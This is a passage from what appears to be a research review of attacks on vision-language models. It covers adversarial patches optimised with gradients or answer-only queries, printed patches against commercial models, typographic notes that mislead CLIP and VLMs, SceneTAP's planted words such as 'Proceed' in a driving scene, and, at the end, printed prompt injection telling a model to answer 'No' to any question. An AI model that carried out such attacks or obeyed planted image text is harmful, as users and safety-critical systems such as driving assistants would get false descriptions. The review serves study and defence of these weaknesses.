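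The captioners are now out of date. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of VLMs, lists convolutional encoders paired with recurrent decoders among early captioning systems. *Modality-Aware Feature Matching in Visual and Vision-Language Applications* (2025) traces the progression from self-critical sequence training to VLMs such as BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. For *CapArena* (2025), Cheng, Song and colleagues collected over 6,000 human judgments on pairs of detailed descriptions and found that the best VLMs matched or surpassed human writers. They call MSCOCO, with its ten-word captions, clearly outdated for evaluating such models.

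CAPatch's caption loss would carry over to a VLM, since it needs only a model that scores one word after another, as VLMs do. The detection and attention terms would not, because they depend on a detector and a single attention module that a typical VLM lacks. Patches built for VLMs came later, from Liu, Chen and Hu, in *Spatial-Spectral Homogeneous Attacks on Physical-World Large Vision-Language Models*, and in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026). Keyword hiding probably gets harder as descriptions get longer. A ten-word caption usually mentions a man once, while a paragraph may mention his face, his jacket and what he is doing at the door, and the patch would have to suppress all of these.

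## Patches against large vision-language models the attacker cannot inspect

Optimising CAPatch required the captioner's gradients, but the operator of a commercial VLM keeps these private and shows outsiders only the finished answer. An attacker can query the model thousands of times and keep the changes that move the answer in the intended direction, or optimise a patch on open models and hope it transfers to the commercial one. Researchers have tried both, mostly on image files. This section first covers what a patch can do to a newer captioner when the attacker has full access.

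### Seven tiles under full control

Parekh's CaptionFool attacks BLIP, which shrinks every picture to 384 × 384 pixels and cuts it into 576 tiles of 16 × 16 pixels. Parekh counts 577, presumably including the extra summary vector that such encoders add. Each encoder layer recomputes every tile's vector as a weighted mix of all the others, and these weights are again called attention. A tile with a high weight in many of these mixes can change features across the whole picture.

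CaptionFool uses attention to choose which image tiles to alter and gradients to set their pixels. Parekh runs a batch of photographs through BLIP, averages the attention weights, and lists the most heavily weighted tiles in each photograph. The method then uses the positions that recur most often across the batch for every later picture. It computes how each pixel value in those tiles affects two losses and adjusts the pixels accordingly, repeating this for 150 rounds. One loss is low when BLIP writes the target sentence. The other concerns attention in the first six layers and has a weight of only 0.005.

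The success rates of 94% to 96% given earlier were measured with seven tiles on 50 unseen MSCOCO photographs. With five tiles, the rate fell to 84% for inoffensive words and 89% for offensive ones, and with three tiles, to 52% and 61%. Among the inoffensive words, the seven-tile rate ranged from 86% for "dough" to 100% for "cake".

Every target had the form "a picture of a ..." with one term swapped in, although the abstract describes the captions as arbitrary. One example caption, produced with three tiles, is "a person on a motorcycle with a bottle". The paper highlights "bottle" as the target, so a caption seems to count as a success when the target word appears, even if the caption still mentions the person. Some successes may therefore be captions with an added object of the kind Brown and colleagues expected.

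CaptionFool is a digital attack that sets pixel values directly in the model's input grid. In a scene four metres wide, one of BLIP's tiles covers about 17 cm and one input pixel about 1 cm. A printed square placed 8 cm too far to the left would spread its pattern over two tiles, and the optimisation doesn't include random shifts, angles or lighting to make the pattern robust to such changes. The seven tile positions are also fixed in the frame, so one may fall on a wall in one picture and on open sky in the next. Parekh's formula adds the pattern to the existing pixel values, whereas a printed patch would replace them. An attacker would therefore need access to the image between the camera and the model. Parekh tested no other captioner and lists transfer to other models as an open question.

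### Searching with text answers

*Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (November 2026) describes HardPatch, a method that needs no gradients. "Hard-label" means the attacker sees only the model's final text, not its probabilities.

The method first finds which parts of the image most affect the model's answer. It divides the image into 49 tiles, blacks them out one at a time, and asks the model the same question for each. It then uses CLIP's text encoder to measure the similarity $S$, from 0 to 1, between each new answer and the original. A tile's importance is $1 - S$, so the tiles that change the answer most rank highest.

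HardPatch next fills the top tile with random noise $\delta$ and tries $K = 200$ slight variations $\Delta_k$ of it. Suppose the target is "I do not know" and the current answer is "A man on a bench". A variation that changes the answer to "I see a man, I think" might score as slightly closer to the target. It gets $\varphi_k = 1$, and a variation that brings the answer no closer gets 0. The noise then moves one step in the average direction of the variations that helped:

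$$\delta' = \delta + \frac{\sum_{k}\varphi_k \Delta_k}{\big\lVert \sum_{k}\varphi_k \Delta_k \big\rVert_2}.$$

After 100 such steps, the method checks whether the answer's similarity to the target exceeds 0.8. If it doesn't, the search moves to the next tile, up to four tiles in total, or about 8% of the picture.

A rough calculation shows why searching one tile at a time helps. If every answer correctly revealed whether a variation helped, the cosine between the averaged step and the best possible step would be about $\sqrt{K/(\pi d)}$, where $d$ is the number of colour values being varied. One tile of LLaVA-1.5's input has 48 × 48 × 3 = 6,912 colour values, which gives a cosine of about 0.10, compared with about 0.014 for the whole picture. Real answers are less informative, since a slight variation often leaves the text unchanged. In the paper's own comparison, noise spread over the whole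 picture needed about twice as many queries and still did worse.

The paper is unclear about how many queries the attack needs. With the stated settings, ranking the tiles takes 49 queries and optimising one tile takes 100 × 200 = 20,000, so a four-tile attack would need about 80,000. But the paper puts the typical total at 100 to 300, which is enough for the ranking and a single step. The running times don't resolve this, since the paper gives 2.4 minutes in one place and 3 to 10 seconds in another. At its figure of 0.1 seconds per query, 20,000 queries would take over half an hour. The difference matters to an attacker who pays per query and wants to avoid notice.

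The figures below are the paper's main captioning results, on MSCOCO photographs. Each is the average similarity between the caption and the target text.

| Target text | BLIP-2 | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown", before the attack | 0.436 | 0.451 | 0.479 | 0.512 |
| "Unknown" | 0.833 | 0.815 | 0.841 | 0.803 |
| "I am sorry" | 0.792 | 0.834 | 0.841 | 0.803 |
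| "I do not know" | 0.775 | 0.809 | 0.825 | 0.799 |
| "I cannot answer" | 0.816 | 0.827 | 0.824 | 0.790 |
| "Bomb" | 0.804 | 0.843 | 0.798 | 0.782 |

These scores aren't success rates, so 0.833 doesn't mean that 83.3% of captions were wrong. The paper defines success as an exact match with the target but doesn't report what share of captions matched for any of the four models. The scores are also hard to interpret because the search stops at 0.8. The average would be close to 0.8 if many pictures had just passed that threshold and some had failed after four tiles. Ordinary captions already score between 0.44 and 0.51 against "Unknown", so in practice the scale doesn't start at zero.

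The noise does more than cover the tiles. Blacking out the tiles without adding noise left similarity to the target between 0.46 and 0.48, and the answers remained more than 0.9 similar to the originals. The ranking matters too, since picking tiles in random order lowered the captioning scores to about 0.7.

Four of the five targets are refusals or non-answers, which leave the user without a description but don't give a false one. The fifth, "Bomb", is a single word naming something that isn't in the picture.

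HardPatch reports no physical test and lists this as a limitation. In digital tests on two commercial models, the average similarity was 0.759 for GPT-4V and 0.772 for Claude 3.5, both below the paper's own threshold.

### A patch that blends into its surroundings

The patch that Liu and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026 is also the product of answer-only search, and they did print it. It starts as an ordinary picture, for instance of a dog, to which the search adds changes of at most 16 out of 255 colour levels. The loss has three parts, two for visibility and one for the attack itself:

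$$L = L_{\text{spatial}} + L_{\text{spectral}} + L_{\text{transform}}.$$

The spatial term compares the patch $p$ with the windows $w$ of the same size around it, normally eight:

$$L_{\text{spatial}} = -\sum_{w} I(p; w), \qquad I(p;w) = \sum_{a,b} P(a,b)\,\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} .$$

$P(a,b)$ is how often pixel value $a$ in the patch coincides with value $b$ in the window. The mutual information $I$ is zero when the two are unrelated and grows as one better predicts the other, so minimising the loss makes the patch's appearance depend more on its surroundings.

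The spectral term uses a discrete cosine transform, as JPEG compression does, to express a picture as a sum of coarse and fine waves. It penalises a patch whose waves differ from those of the region it covers, or that compression alters differently from the picture as a whole. Some patch detectors check for these differences.

The third term brings in the target sentence $y$. With $f(v)$ for the model's answer to the patched picture $v$, and $g$ for an encoder that turns text into a vector,

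$$L_{\text{transform}} = 2 - \cos\big(g(f(v)), g(y)\big) - \cos\big(g(f(T(v))), g(y)\big).$$

The attack must work on both the original picture and the picture after a random transformation $T$. This is EOT with a wider range of transformations than CAPatch used. $T$ alters saturation and brightness, rotates the patch by up to 30 degrees, resizes it by up to 15% and bends it by up to 10% of its size, as cloth bends when its wearer moves. The background shifts separately to imitate a moving camera, and a blending step then merges it with the patch.

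A 15% range of sizes is narrow. For a patch optimised at two metres, it covers distances of about 1.7 to 2.4 metres. The transformations also don't model the printer's colours or the camera's image processor.

The search tries random small changes, using up to 10,000 queries. Each change gets a vote for or against it, depending on whether the answer's similarity to the target exceeds 0.55. The published update rule uses only these votes, so it isn't clear how the two visibility terms affect the search.

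In the digital test on MSCOCO photographs, the models gave the target answer "I don't know" word for word in 84.7% to 87.5% of cases, depending on the model. Liu and colleagues also tried two targets that describe a false scene. The attack succeeded in 84.4% to 87.5% of cases with "A photo of a cat" and in 79.8% to 83.5% with a sentence about a mountain view. All figures are averages over classification, captioning and VQA, and the paper doesn't report captioning separately.

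For the physical test, the researchers printed patches, placed them in real scenes and took 100 photographs. The table shows how often the answer matched the target exactly, again averaged over the three tasks.

| Model | "I don't know" | "I want to destroy the whole world together" |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 75.7% | 71.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 72.3% | 69.9% |
| Flamingo | 71.5% | 71.0% |
| BLIP-2 | 73.1% | 70.7% |

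Printing and photographing lowered the attack's results by 7 to 14 percentage points compared with the digital results for the same sentences, a remarkably small drop for such faint changes. Wei and colleagues found a far larger drop for one patch against person detectors when they moved from digital tests to real cameras.

The paper gives few details that could explain the difference. It doesn't name the printer or the camera and doesn't report distances or light levels. It also has no control in which the same dog picture was printed without the changes. With 100 photographs, the standard error is around 4 points, so the differences between the four models could easily be due to chance. Because the patch is matched to its surroundings, an attacker would have to know the exact spot and photograph it beforehand.

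The printed patches were never tested with a false description as the target. Their targets were "I don't know", which is a refusal, and a sentence about destroying the world, which would alarm anyone who read it. The false descriptions of a mountain view and a cat would have been more useful to test.

### Answer-only search elsewhere

Other results make the high rates for exact sentences look surprising. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) also relies only on text answers, in attacks on image files, but its goal was easier because the model only had to deny that a picture contained the object it showed. The attack succeeded in 26.3% and 28.1% of cases for two versions of Llama 3.2 Vision. Images optimised on other models and transferred directly did better, at 57.9% and 63.2%, and starting the queries from those images raised the rates to 71.9% and 70.2%.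 These results don't contradict those of Liu and colleagues, since the models and search methods differ, but they are a good reason to want a replication.

*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari et al., 2026) reports higher success rates from a similar search on three VLMs built for driving. The search ran for 150 rounds, each testing 20 random directions forwards and backwards, for a total of about 6,000 queries per patch. The total would be 30,000 if every candidate was tested under five random transformations, as the paper describes. The models recommended the attacker's chosen unsafe action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without an attack. The patches respected limits meant to keep them printable, but they were tested only in the CARLA driving simulator.

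The same group then measured how well patches transfer between the three models. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) reports transfer rates of 73% to 91%, where each rate is a patch's success on another model divided by its success on the model it was made for. Patches worked in 78.5% to 89.1% of frames on their own model and in 64.7% to 79.4% on another. The researchers attribute part of the transfer to CLIP-type image encoders and consider the model with a different variant partly isolated. The evidence for isolation is thin because that model's vulnerability score was 0.81, close to the most vulnerable model's 0.82. These tests were also run entirely in simulation.

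### Printed patches in front of commercial models

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *PhysPatch*, photographed printed patches and gave the pictures to commercial models. Their attack relies on transfer and needs no queries to the target while the patch is being optimised. They take three open CLIP encoders $\phi_i$ and a picture $I_{\text{tar}}$ of what the model should see, and change the patched picture $I_{\text{adv}}$ until its features resemble those of the target picture. The main part of the loss is

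$$L_{\text{global}} = \sum_{i=1}^{3}\Big(1 - \cos\big(\phi_i(I_{\text{adv}}),\, \phi_i(I_{\text{tar}})\big)\Big).$$

A second part does the same for the features of individual regions. The assumption is that a commercial model's encoder organises pictures similarly, so that features close to "stop sign" in CLIP are also close to "stop sign" in the commercial encoder.

The patch was meant to make each model report a stop sign that wasn't there. The researchers asked each model to describe the object most likely to influence the car's next decision. They used GPT-4o to score how closely the answer matched the target, and counted a similarity score of 0.5 as a success. The patch covered about 1% of the image and sat on a surface, such as a parked vehicle, that GPT-4o had picked as suitable for an advertisement.

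For the physical test, Guo and colleagues added the penalties for abrupt jumps and unprintable colours described earlier. They used EOT with sizes from 0.25 to 1.25 times the original, a much wider range than Liu and colleagues allowed. They printed the patches on an Epson printer and photographed ten street scenes with a phone.

| Model | 992 driving photographs, digital | Ten street scenes, digital | Ten street scenes, printed |
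|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B Vision | 37.2% | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 40.3% | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.5% | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.4% | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

With two successes in ten, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 52%, by the Bayesian interval used earlier for CAPatch. The test shows that a printed patch can sometimes make a commercial model report a sign that isn't there, but it is too small to estimate precisely how often. An older type of patch, printed for comparison, never succeeded with any of the four models, so a strange piece of paper alone probably doesn't make them report a stop sign.

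However, the patch may work partly because it resembles the target object. Guo and colleagues observe that patches made this way take on some of the target's visible features. Reporting a stop sign when the image contains a faint picture of one is a more understandable error than describing a bird on a man's chest. A printed stop sign, faded to the same strength, would have been a useful control.

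GPT-4o came out in 2024, and the other two commercial models in 2025. No comparable test with a printed patch and an ordinary camera appears to have been published for GPT-5, Gemini 3 or any commercial model released in 2026. There also seems to be no such test in which a commercial model was simply asked for a caption. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026), which concerns patches for thermal cameras, uses GPT-5 only to score the answers of older open models.

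Altered image files can still fool newer commercial models. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) shows GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 describing a scene the attacker chose instead of the original one. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 do the same, in one case reporting elephants in a picture of a pizza. Both attacks were optimised on other models, so transfer works against recent systems too. But these are selected examples, and the attacker controlled the image file, which an attacker using a printed sheet cannot do.

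## Misleading words placed on everyday objects

Every patch described so far took a long computation to make, but some attacks need only pen and paper. In March 2021, researchers at OpenAI stuck a handwritten note reading "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple, and CLIP labelled the apple an iPod. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, called this a typographic attack and noted that anyone can carry it out, "including six year olds." News reports such as The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* showed the apple and described a dog that CLIP labelled a pizza because the word "pizza" appeared in the picture.

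### Why a written word counts as evidence

Misleading words can fool CLIP because its training rewarded the encoder for picking out each image's own caption from a large batch. If an image shows a shop with "bakery" painted over the door and the caption mentions a bakery, the encoder can find the match by recognising the loaves in the window or by reading the sign. Reading may well be easier, since few of the other captions contain that word. The loss rewards both methods equally and has no term for distinguishing an object from its written name. This rarely causes errors on web images, because packaging, shop signs and book covers usually name things correctly.

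Goh and colleagues examined individual neurons in one version of CLIP and found many that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* gives the example of a neuron that responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Adding dollar signs to a photograph of a dog made CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank.

The arithmetic shows why. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a short text for each possible label. Goh and colleagues approximate the score of label $c$ as

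$$\text{score}(c) \approx \frac{x^{\top} W y_c}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y_c\rVert},$$

where $x$ lists the activations of the image neurons, $y_c$ is the vector for the label's text, and $W$ is a learned matrix. The product $W y_c$ gives each neuron a weight for that label. A neuron with a large weight for "piggy bank" raises the score by the same amount whether a pink china pig or a row of dollar signs activated it. By this stage of the computation, the score no longer depends on which of the two was in the picture.

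Later research looked for the same effect in transformer versions of CLIP. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, describe written words as competing with visual evidence for the final similarity score. They cite work that traces the effect to certain attention heads in the later layers, which carry word information into the vector that summarises the image. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, identified such heads in five CLIP variants, and *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) also traces the problem to specific components. In both papers, intervening on these components restored many correct labels without retraining, so the encoder must still have held information about the object when it produced the wrong label.

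Goh and colleagues also measured how often the attack works. They added the text to image files because labeling real objects with duct tape and markers doesn't scale. They placed the same text at eight fixed positions on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing 7% to 8% of the pixels, and counted an attack as successful when CLIP ranked the intended label first. With "trash" added, CLIP classified 95.4% of the pictures as a waste container. "Shark" led it to classify 62.2% as a great white shark, "meow" 46.5% as a Siamese cat, and the dollar signs 36.4% as a piggy bank.

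These rates are for words the researchers chose because they worked, which they found by inspecting neurons or trying short class names. In some cases, the classifier also had low confidence in the correct label before the words were added. In the paper's example, it gave "Chihuahua" only 17.5%. After the word "pizza" was added eight times across the dog, it gave "pizza" 83.7%.

As with Brown and colleagues' toaster sticker, the classifier had to give a single label, and "an apple with a note on it" wasn't on its list. A captioner could mention both the fruit and the note. People who experimented with CLIP soon afterwards found that better-worded labels prevented many of the errors.

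### Handwritten notes in 1,162 photographs

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tested the attack on a much larger scale with handwritten text. Nine people with nine different phones photographed objects in homes, shops and streets, each next to a post-it note with an unrelated English word or short phrase on it. The 1,162 photographs cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words or phrases, from "lemon" to "no left turn".

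The researchers made two more versions of every photograph. In one, they painted over the writing in the colour of the note, leaving it blank. In the other, they digitally wrote the word back in a standard font. Many patch studies lack a control like the blank note, which has the same size and position as the original and differs only in the missing word.

The test covered 99 CLIP-type encoders and twelve VLMs. An encoder had to score the photograph as closer to the object's name than to the word on the note. A VLM had to answer (a) or (b) to say which of the two the image depicts. Guessing would give 50%. The table shows the accuracy of selected models.

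| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Encoders* | | | |
| OpenAI CLIP (ViT-L/14, 336 pixels) | 99.2% | 33.9% | 65.4 |
| CLIP design trained on LAION-2B (ViT-B/16) | 98.7% | 69.2% | 29.6 |
| SigLIP (ViT-B/16) | 99.2% | 81.4% | 17.8 |
| *VLMs* | | | |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 39.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% | 40.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 14.1 |
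| Gemma 3 4B | 97.2% | 58.1% | 39.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 47.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% | 27.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% | 11.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% | 14.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 8.2 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 2.7 |

The blank note did almost no harm, so the word causes the losses. OpenAI's CLIP labeled about two out of three photographs with the word instead of the object. SigLIP, a later encoder with a different contrastive loss, did considerably better but still lost 18 points.

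The 99 encoders lost an average of 26 points. That average includes 13 encoders trained on comparatively little data, which the notes hardly affected. Without them, the average loss is about 30 points. One of the 13, trained on 128 million samples from a collection called DataComp, scored 89.8% with blank notes and 90.6% with words. The same design trained on 13 billion samples fell from 98.9% to 79.3%. The smaller training run probably never taught the encoder to read.

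The choice of training images also affects robustness. Westerhoff and colleagues compared encoders of the same design trained on different selections from one pool of web images. Accuracy under attack was 88.7% with the unfiltered pool and 71.2% with only the image-caption pairs that OpenAI's CLIP rated as good matches. Because CLIP responds to written text, it presumably gives higher ratings to images that contain words from their captions, so filtering with it would make the next model respond to written text too.

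Encoders that cut the picture into smaller tiles were generally easier to fool, perhaps because a finer grid captures handwriting better. Accuracy also fell as the note took up more of the picture. A note across the room should therefore reduce accuracy less than one beside the object, although the researchers didn't vary distance systematically.

On average, digital words were a reasonable substitute for handwriting. They lowered the encoders' scores by 36 points, compared with 26 for handwriting, and affected the VLMs about as much as handwriting did. The results matched less closely on individual photographs. Handwriting fooled the average VLM in 325 of the 1,162 photographs, and the digital word fooled it in only 201 of those 325. A digital test can therefore estimate how vulnerable a model is, but it is poor at predicting whether a particular note will work.

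### What a larger language model changes

The LLaVA models in the table all use the OpenAI CLIP image encoder that scored 33.9% on its own. Accuracy rose to about 58% with a language model of 7 or 13 billion parameters, and to 85% with one of 34 billion. The language model evidently corrects much of what the encoder alone gets wrong. One likely reason is that CLIP reduces the picture to a single vector before choosing a label, whereas LLaVA's language model receives hundreds of vectors, many of them from parts of the picture that show the object and not the note.

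Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that larger language models reduce the vulnerability, but their evidence for an effect of size itself is weaker than this suggests. LLaVA was no more accurate with 13 billion parameters than with 7 billion, and Gemma 3 was less accurate with 12 billion than with 4 billion. The 34-billion LLaVA did better than the smaller versions, but it also appears to use a language model from a different family, so the improvement may not be due to size. Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, did worse than the 34-billion LLaVA. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did best, but their sizes are unknown.

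The larger LLaVA models also score higher on ordinary text-reading tests, so their resistance to the note can't come from failing to read it. The bare encoders were vulnerable because they could read, but a capable language model can apparently read the word and still treat it as a word on a piece of paper. Westerhoff and colleagues mention the opposite finding for images that contain instructions, where models that read better were easier to mislead.

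Replacing the encoder didn't help. The researchers trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 7B with an encoder that scores 74.8% on the notes by itself, more than twice the original encoder's score. The new model got 45.5% of the attacked photographs right, compared with 54.7% for the original. It was also worse with blank notes, at 89.7% against 97.2%, so the notes lowered both versions' accuracy by a similar number of points. This was a single attempt with one small language model and no tuning. Adding a one-sentence warning about typographic attacks to the prompt also made little difference.

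### Newer models

Small models have improved since then. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, tested four newer VLMs on the photographs with handwritten words. InternVL3.5-8B answered 78.7% correctly, Qwen2.5-VL-7B 89.7%, LLaVA-OneVision-8B 92.9% and GPT-4.1 mini 99.1%. The three open models are about the size of the LLaVA model that scored 58.4%, so the improvement is large for models of that size, although the test set-ups may differ in detail.

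The same models did much worse on another set of images, with digital misleading text that a VLM had written to suit each picture. The three open models answered only 4.5% to 17.1% of those questions correctly, and GPT-4.1 mini answered 54.8%. A model that ignores "taxi" on a note beside a clock may still be misled by a word chosen to suit the picture.

All four models date from 2025 or earlier. No test with photographed notes appears to have been published for a model released in 2026. The closest substitute is *VisualTrust* (2026), in which Zhu, Xu and colleagues digitally added short claims about what happens in 2,811 videos to the videos themselves. Each false claim differed from a true one in a single fact, and neither version covered the part of the picture needed to answer the question. Eleven VLMs answered multiple-choice questions about 5,063 such cases. The researchers reworded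 or dropped questions that the on-screen text could legitimately answer.

Average accuracy was 90.1% without a claim, 98.5% with a true claim and 51.9% with a false one. When a model had answered correctly without a claim, adding a false claim switched it to the suggested answer in 42.8% of cases and to another wrong answer in only 0.6%. The gain from true claims, together with the loss from false ones, suggests that the models use on-screen text as evidence whether it is true or false, much as CLIP did with the apple.

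Model size made little difference. Qwen3.5 scored 47.1% under false claims with 9 billion parameters and 50.9% with 397 billion. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most resistant, but even at its highest reasoning setting, its score fell from 90.9% to 70.9%. These results make it less likely that larger language models alone will solve the problem.

Results from captions laid over video don't show that a paper note would have the same effect. An overlaid caption looks like a statement by whoever made the video, and viewers normally have reason to believe it. A full sentence about the scene is also more persuasive than a single noun on a post-it. Zhu and colleagues make a similar distinction, treating a filmed street sign as part of the visual evidence and overlaid text as a claim about that evidence.

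### Which word, and where

In *SceneTAP*, Cao, Xing and colleagues (2024) tested which kinds of word mislead a model most often. They took 100 pictures with questions that LLaVA-1.5 13B had answered correctly and wrote one of four kinds of word in the middle of each picture. For a question about what was on a person's left wrist, the four words were "Jessica," which is unrelated to the question or the picture; "bench," which names something in the scene but can't be on a wrist; "tattoo," which could be the answer but isn't suggested by anything in the picture; and "bracelet," which could be the answer and fits the scene. Possible answers that fit the scene fooled the model most often, and unrelated words least often.

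Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,810 pictures with two newer models and found that relevance to the question matters most. If a word was irrelevant to the question, whether it fitted the picture made little difference. Among words that could answer the question, those that fitted the picture did 10 to 12 percentage points less damage. The two studies define a good fit differently, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Cao and colleagues looked for false answers that are plausible in the scene, while Lu and colleagues used words that the picture supports, which could push a model toward the correct answer.

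This finding changes how the SCAM results should be read. The word on the note had no connection with the object, but the test made it relevant by offering it as one of only two possible answers. A real-world attacker can't count on the user's question including the word, so the same notes would probably do less harm when a user asks an open question.

A word's meaning matters much more than its appearance. In a sample of 600 attacked pictures, two VLMs answered 57.1% of questions correctly. Lu and colleagues then blurred, shrank, rotated or faded the words, or changed the font, and accuracy rose only to 64.6%. When they changed or removed the meaning, for instance by using random letters, accuracy rose to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% for unattacked pictures. Blur and low contrast help ruin optimised patches when they are printed and photographed, but a word stays effective as long as the model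 can read it.

Placement is less well studied. Cao and colleagues moved a false word across two pictures in steps of ten pixels, measuring at each point how far the model's score for the wrong answer exceeded its score for the right one. The word "gray" worked best near the towel when the question was about the colour of a white towel, and "plate" worked best near the snake's body when the question was about a snake. The result is plausible, but two pictures are weak evidence for a general rule.

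### From a freezer to "vegetables"

SceneTAP turns these observations into an automatic procedure. Let $I$ be the picture, $q$ the question, $t$ the false text and $p$ its position. The attack produces a changed picture $\tilde I = \mathcal{T}(I, t, p)$, and the goal is $\mathcal{V}(\tilde I, q) = t$, where $\mathcal{V}$ is the model under attack. The attack uses no gradients, and GPT-4o plans it given the picture, the question and the correct answer.

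In one of the paper's examples, the picture shows a freezer with an ice-cream advertisement on its door and the word "hielo", Spanish for ice. The wrong option in the two-choice question is "vegetables". GPT-4o first lists the parts of the picture that are relevant to the question, here the freezer and its advertisement. It then takes the wrong option as the false answer or, if the question is open, invents an answer that is wrong but believable. Finally, it shortens the answer to a few simple words, in this case "veggies".

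The next step is to choose where the word goes. A separate program, Segment Anything, divides the picture into numbered regions and discards the very small ones. GPT-4o selects a surface near the object in question that could plausibly carry writing, in this case the wall above the freezer. It then reviews this choice and picks a better spot if the word would cover or change what the question is about, or would sit somewhere odd, such as on grass or a face.

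Finally, GPT-4o describes the change in a sentence, and TextDiffuser, an image generator specialised in lettering, redraws that part of the wall with "veggies" on it. The target model then receives an image of a freezer under a label that gives the wrong answer to the question, and the attack succeeds if the model answers "vegetables". In the paper's opening illustration, pedestrians are crossing in front of a car, and the right advice to the driver is to slow down. When the word "Proceed" is added to the picture, the model advises the driver to proceed.

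Cao and colleagues used LLaVA to test how much each step contributes. Planning the word helped with open questions but not with two-choice ones, as expected, since their wrong option is already fixed. Placing the word near the object helped with both. The review step made the picture look more natural but slightly lowered the success rate, and the image generator then raised it again.

### How often GPT-4o was misled

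The published success rates need to be compared with the rates for pictures with no attack in them, so the table includes both. Each rate is the share of GPT-4o's answers that the researchers scored as successful attacks. The comparison attack writes the word in the middle of the picture. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Type of question | No attack | Word in the middle | SceneTAP | Right answers lost, at least |
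|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object recognition | 0.2% | 6.4% | 7.8% | 7.6% |
| Colour and other attributes | 3.1% | 10.8% | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| Counting | 2.4% | 6.8% | 15.3% | 13.2% |
| Common sense | 6.6% | 26.0% | 39.0% | 34.7% |
| Driving (LingoQA) | 47.1% | 50.9% | 73.4% | 49.7% |
| General questions (VQAv2) | 35.6% | 39.8% | 52.4% | 26.1% |

The first column must count ordinary wrong answers, since its pictures contain no attack. On the driving questions, GPT-4o's answers to these pictures were scored wrong 47.1% of the time. Some of those answers may have been acceptable but worded differently from the reference answer, a common problem with open questions. The 73.4% figure therefore doesn't mean that SceneTAP misled the model that often.

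A fairer measure is the share of right answers that the attack turned into wrong ones. With $w_0$ for the error rate without the attack and $w_1$ for the rate with it, that share is at least

$$\frac{w_1 - w_0}{1 - w_0}.$$

For driving, this gives 26.3 points out of a possible 52.9, or about half. The figure is a minimum because if any answers changed from wrong to right, more must have changed from right to wrong. On this measure, the attack is weak when the object is plainly visible and much stronger when the question calls for judgment. With 500 general questions, the rise from 35.6% to 52.4% is far too large to be chance.

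The open models were easier to mislead. LLaVA's error rate on object recognition rose from 1.2% to 39.4%, although writing the word in the middle raised it slightly more, to 43.8%. The published table gives MiniGPT-v2 identical figures for attributes and for counting under every attack, which looks like a copying error.

It isn't clear that a model should ignore the word when it answers questions about driving. Another of the paper's pictures has the phrase "Red light" added to a street scene. Drivers have to obey written signs, so a model that ignored all text would avoid this error but make others, such as missing instructions on real signs.

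It is also uncertain how natural the altered pictures look. GPT-4o graded them on ten criteria, including lighting, perspective and shadows. SceneTAP averaged between 4.7 and 6.1 out of 10, which is better than the 0.1 to 3.3 for simpler attacks but not close to invisible. No human viewers graded the pictures, and GPT-4o was also the planner and one of the targets.

### Four printed scenes

All these figures come from altered image files. For the physical version, Cao and colleagues printed the planned words, stuck them in the planned places and took new photographs. They show four scenes with the answers of four VLMs, including GPT-4o. These examples show that a planned word can still mislead a VLM after printing, but the paper gives no success rate or count of failed attempts. The SCAM photographs are much better evidence that writing physically placed in a scene misleads VLMs, although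 their words were unrelated to the objects and the questions offered only two answers.

The planner also has the picture, the exact question and the right answer before it chooses a word, and it tailors each word to that combination. Having this information is realistic for an attack on a fixed camera whose operator always asks the same thing, or on a driving system with a standard question about what to do next. It is much less realistic for an attack on a blind person's phone, where the attacker can't foresee the angle of the photograph or the question. "Veggies" above a freezer has no effect on the answer if the user asks whether the shop is open. An attacker who can't guess the question needs words that work whatever the user asks, and the obvious candidate is an instruction to the model.

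## Printed instructions that work without knowing the user's question

Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, presented the Physical Prompt Injection Attack (PPIA). It places a printed instruction on an ordinary object, such as a paper bag. The text addresses the model by name, with an instruction to give a fixed answer, such as "No", whatever the user asks. The researchers call PPIA the first practical attack of this kind, although CHAI, which uses printed words against robots, came out in 2025.

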